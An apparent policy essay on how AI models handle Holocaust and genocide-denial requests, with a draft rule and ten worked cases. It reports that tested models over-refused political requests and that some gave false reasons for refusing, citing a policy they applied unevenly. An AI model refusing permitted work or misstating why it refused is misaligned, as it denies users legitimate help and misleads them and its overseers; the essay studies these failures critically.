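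A user's stated intent still matters when it is harmful. People have little reason to invent a hateful purpose, so an admission is much better evidence than an innocent explanation. OpenAI tells its models to refuse a user who indicates an illicit purpose, even if the models would give someone else the same information. Similarly, a model that would normally help anyone lay out a leaflet should refuse a user who plans to deliver a denialist one to Jewish neighbours' homes.

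For most new text, a model can apply a rule based on what a stranger would conclude from reading the text without the conversation, so the rule doesn't depend on the author's motives. A persuasive essay denying that the gas chambers existed would mislead the stranger about rooms in which the SS murdered Jews, but a list of deniers' claims, each followed by the evidence against it, would not.

This test doesn't work for translation, because an accurate translation of a denial pamphlet is still denial. For translation requests, the response also has to depend on whether the user supplied the text, which is clear from the conversation without asking about motives.

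A developer should therefore drop the platforms' requirement that users make their intent clear, and have the model take a harmful purpose into account only when the user reveals one. The model may still ask questions that would improve its answer, such as how old the pupils are.

### Over-removal

A filter that blocks a forbidden subject also blocks people with good reasons to mention it. Gahntz notes that the image generator Midjourney once blocked prompts containing words such as "cervix" to prevent sexualised pictures. A filter on "gas chamber" would likewise block a pupil's homework question.

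Developers seldom report how often such mistakes happen. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked refusals by models from OpenAI and DeepSeek and found the rates "low but not negligible". The models differed in which topics they refused most, and a model's treatment of the same topic could change over time. A teacher may therefore find that a model refuses a question it answered last month.

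But a model can often answer accurately, which is better than either refusing or complying. If the flagged posts in the earlier example had been questions to a chatbot, the model could have given the same accurate answers to the 19,800 legitimate ones and the 9,000 from deniers, so it would not have needed to tell them apart.

This does not help when someone wants a translation, a short story or a persuasive essay. Stating a fact does not fulfil those requests, so the model still has to decide how much of the task to do. The model can also get the facts wrong, particularly about little-known massacres.

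Users are less likely to discover a mistaken refusal than a mistaken removal. In many cases Meta has to notify the user of a removal and offer an appeal, while a chatbot may just decline. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models by asking for flyers and poems that criticised governments and leaders. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it. The Board sent its requests from an Australian internet address, so the restrictive countries' laws did not apply.

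The Board used a few prompts, could not determine the cause, and did not test requests about denial. But a user who wants a flyer criticising a government for denying a genocide is making the same kind of request, and may be most likely to get a refusal when that government also punishes its critics.

Some models in the test gave false reasons for refusing. They refused requests about Xi Jinping or Mohammed bin Salman, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, but wrote flyers against Donald Trump or King Charles. The Oversight Board warns that a model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable, and wants companies to tell users clearly when a law, a company policy or government pressure has affected an answer.

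Giving the real reason for a refusal is easy when a separate filter blocks the request, because the company can record which filter it was. It is much harder when the refusal comes from training, since no record shows which example caused it. Willner thought a model's stated reasons were useful whether or not they were real reasoning, because an engineer can change the rule and test it again. A user who gets a false reason can't change the rule and retest it.

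Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* points out that Meta is the only company tested that the Board can formally influence. Companies could follow a simpler suggestion from Gahntz without the Board's involvement by publishing how often their systems reject prompts and why.

This lesson applies to models better than the platforms' other three. A developer should measure over-refusal as carefully as harmful answers, and train the model to check first whether an accurate answer would be enough.

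### Scholarly exemption

Historians, teachers and moderators need to read denial to explain or remove it, whether they find it on a platform or ask a model about it. The exemption for this work is easier for them to use with a model, because the model can write the necessary commentary itself.

But the user can easily remove that commentary, so the arrangement of the text matters. If the model writes a page of deniers' arguments followed by a page of answers, a propagandist can keep only the first page. Putting each claim and its answer in the same paragraph means the propagandist has to extract the claims and rewrite them persuasively. This does not prevent misuse, but it removes most of the benefit of using the model, because deniers' claims are already easy to find in their own publications.

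A reader can miss the context even when nobody has removed it. Yang and Crosier Samuel's class discussed a Facebook post quoting Goebbels, which the user had shared to criticise false information. Some students wanted to remove the post because it looked like an inspirational quotation and might seem to endorse Goebbels. Others thought the exception for educational material should protect it. A slight majority favoured leaving it up.

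The exemption should therefore cover quotation, analysis and work on existing documents, but not requests for new, finished propaganda. Even if a scholar asks, the model would be creating the thing the scholar wants to study.

### A draft rule

A developer could turn these conclusions into a short rule:

1. State the documented facts of a genocide accurately, however the user phrases the request. Correct a false premise before answering the rest.
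2. Do not write new text that would work as denial or distortion if someone copied it out of the conversation. A disclaimer or a stated purpose does not change this.
3. Quote and explain denialist claims when refuting or analysing them, and keep each claim next to its answer.
4. Translate, summarise or classify text that the user supplies, without strengthening its argument.
5. Discuss whether the legal term "genocide" fits an event as long as the discussion states the killings accurately and reports any court rulings. Do not treat the intent behind the Holocaust as an open question.
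6. Do not ask about a user's purpose in order to decide whether to refuse. Take a hateful purpose into account if the user reveals one.
7. When declining part of a task, name that part and help with the rest.

The rule covers all documented genocides, as YouTube's does, because a model already has some knowledge of many more events than a moderator could learn. The developer would still have to test the model on less famous ones. The clause on supplied text leaves out grammar correction, which OpenAI allows, to avoid improving propaganda. Archivists lose little from this, since they usually want the original wording.

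A short rule needs examples. OpenAI compares its Model Spec to a constitution that needs case law to settle unforeseen cases. It says it prefers examples near a difficult boundary, and argues that without such detail the public can't debate what a model should refuse.

The developer would also have to train the model on the rule, not just include it in the system prompt. In an experiment for the Harvard class, Hugh Van Deventer gave two versions of a small DeepSeek model different instructions, ranging from none to 30 rules, and tested how often each version refused harmless requests. Yang and Crosier Samuel report that no instructions or only a vague one tended to increase these refusals, but that training mattered much more. Larger models may follow a detailed prompt better.

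### Ten requests

| Request | Outcome under the draft rule | Deciding reason | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How many Jews died in the Holocaust?" | Answer nearly six million and explain how historians know | An accurate answer is enough | Easy |
| A leaflet calling the Auschwitz gas chambers a hoax | Decline, explain that the SS murdered Jews in them, and offer deniers' claims with the evidence against each | The leaflet would work as denial on its own | Easy |
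| A denier's speech for a novel | Write the scene, but not a long speech that would work as propaganda outside the book | A reader could copy the speech without the story | Hard |
| A refutation of a denialist report about cyanide at Auschwitz | Write it, quoting each claim and answering it with the forensic and documentary evidence | The claims stay next to their answers | Easy |
| A translation of denialist posts for a moderation team | Translate them accurately and add a separate note that their claims are false, unless the team asks for the translation alone | The user supplied the text | Easy |
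| 500 invented denialist posts to train a classifier | Label existing posts and write legitimate examples, but do not write the denial | The posts would be new propaganda | Hard |
| A classroom debate on whether to call the killing of the Armenians genocide | Write arguments about the legal term, with the deportations and massacres as agreed facts | The dispute concerns the label, not the killings | Hard |
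| A meme making fun of people who deny a genocide | Write it if the joke itself shows that the denial is false or absurd | People will share it without the conversation | Hard |
| "Who made up the six million figure?" | Explain that nobody did, and that historians established it from Nazi records, population data and other evidence | The question contains a falsehood | Easy |
| Exhibit text for a museum display of Nazi propaganda | Write it, identify any quoted propaganda and explain what was false | The text teaches visitors about the source | Easy, if the facts are right |

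The translation is easy because the outcome does not depend on whether the user really works for a moderation team.

The museum text is easy to permit but needs careful checking. The model should not invent a witness, a quotation or a catalogue number to make the label more vivid. Visitors may photograph the label by itself, so the correction should appear on the same panel as the propaganda, not at the end of the exhibition.

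### The novelist's denier

A novelist can reasonably object to the draft rule. Fiction about extremism is weaker if the extremists sound stupid, and a reader may learn more from a persuasive character whom nobody interrupts. If the model always has someone refute each false statement, it will write lessons instead of dialogue. It would also impose a moral style on a writer who could write the speech without the model's help.

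On the other hand, a polished three-page speech denying the genocide is still denial after someone removes the character's name. A propagandist could even request it without lying about writing a novel, by writing a poor one around the speech.

The model can usually help with the novel without writing a denial pamphlet. It can show the denier flattering a lonely teenager, changing the subject when a survivor's granddaughter asks about her family, or growing angry over a document. It can include short false claims that the scene shows to be false, but leave out invented statistics and chemical arguments. A writer who needs a long, uninterrupted monologue will get less help than they want. This is a real drawback, and a developer who values artistic freedom more highly could reasonably allow the monologue.

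### Training examples for a classifier

The classifier request is difficult because refusing to write invented denial posts could leave more denial online. Willner said training a conventional classifier takes thousands or tens of thousands of examples. A moderation team may have very few examples in a small language, or few of polite denial that never mentions Jews. Invented examples could help the team catch posts like the Squidward meme, which two reviewers missed.

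But a propagandist would also want 500 varied, convincing posts for a campaign, and the model cannot check who is asking. OpenAI makes no "good cause" exception for restricted or sensitive material, which may include such posts. Hugging Face's experience suggests that a promise to use material only for research is hard to enforce.

The team can instead give a language model the written rule and ask it to judge each post, which needs far fewer examples than training a classifier. It can also ask the model to write hundreds of history lessons, survivors' memorial notices and criticisms of denial that a classifier might wrongly flag. Training the classifier on these would reduce over-removal, and the model could write most of them without repeating any denialist claim.

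If the team still needs invented examples of denial, the developer could provide them through a separate research programme that checks applicants and limits what they may do with the material. A contract and a named institution are much better evidence than a claim made in a chat. But small organisations might struggle to qualify, and they may be the ones moderating the languages with the fewest examples.

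### The debate about a word

A debate about the term "genocide" can teach pupils what the 1948 Genocide Convention requires and why intent matters. If a model refuses to help, pupils may first encounter the argument in material that also denies the massacres. The lesson can include Turkey's official position without presenting it as history.

The objection is that a debate with two equal teams may suggest that historians are equally divided, which they are not. It could also force an Armenian pupil to listen to classmates argue that the murder of their family was not genocide.

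The draft rule permits the debate because both teams must accept that the Ottoman authorities organised the deportation and killing of Armenian civilians. The model should add that most historians of the subject call it genocide, and that no international court ever tried those responsible. It could also suggest a better question, such as whether governments should use the word "genocide" before a court has ruled.

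The same worksheet would need different facts for Srebrenica, where two international courts have found genocide. The pupils could discuss whether the judges applied the definition well, as long as the worksheet makes clear that the courts have ruled. For the Holocaust, the model should decline to write an argument that the Nazis did not intend genocide, because denying that intent is a form of Holocaust denial.

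### The meme

The meme is harder to judge than an essay because it contains few words. Reslan told the Harvard class that a written answer can include its reasoning, while an image offers much less context. The user may explain the joke to the model, but people who later see the picture will not have that explanation.

Suppose a user asks for a version of the Two Buttons meme about the Turkish government. Readers can understand the joke without seeing the conversation, so the model should help by the standard of the Oversight Board's majority. The minority's concern that readers might misunderstand it still partly applies, especially since someone could crop the picture to a single button.

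Unlike Facebook, the model can reduce that risk by suggesting changes before anyone sees the meme. It might add a label to the sweating figure or replace the second button with a less insulting version of the same excuse. If the changes would ruin the joke, the model should make the original version, because its meaning is already clear to most readers.

By contrast, the model should decline to draw a cartoon character whose speech bubble gives false "fun facts" about the Holocaust if nothing in the picture undermines them. Even if the user promises that it is parody, the joke exists only in the user's explanation. The model could instead draw another character asking the first for a source, and the first searching through an empty folder.
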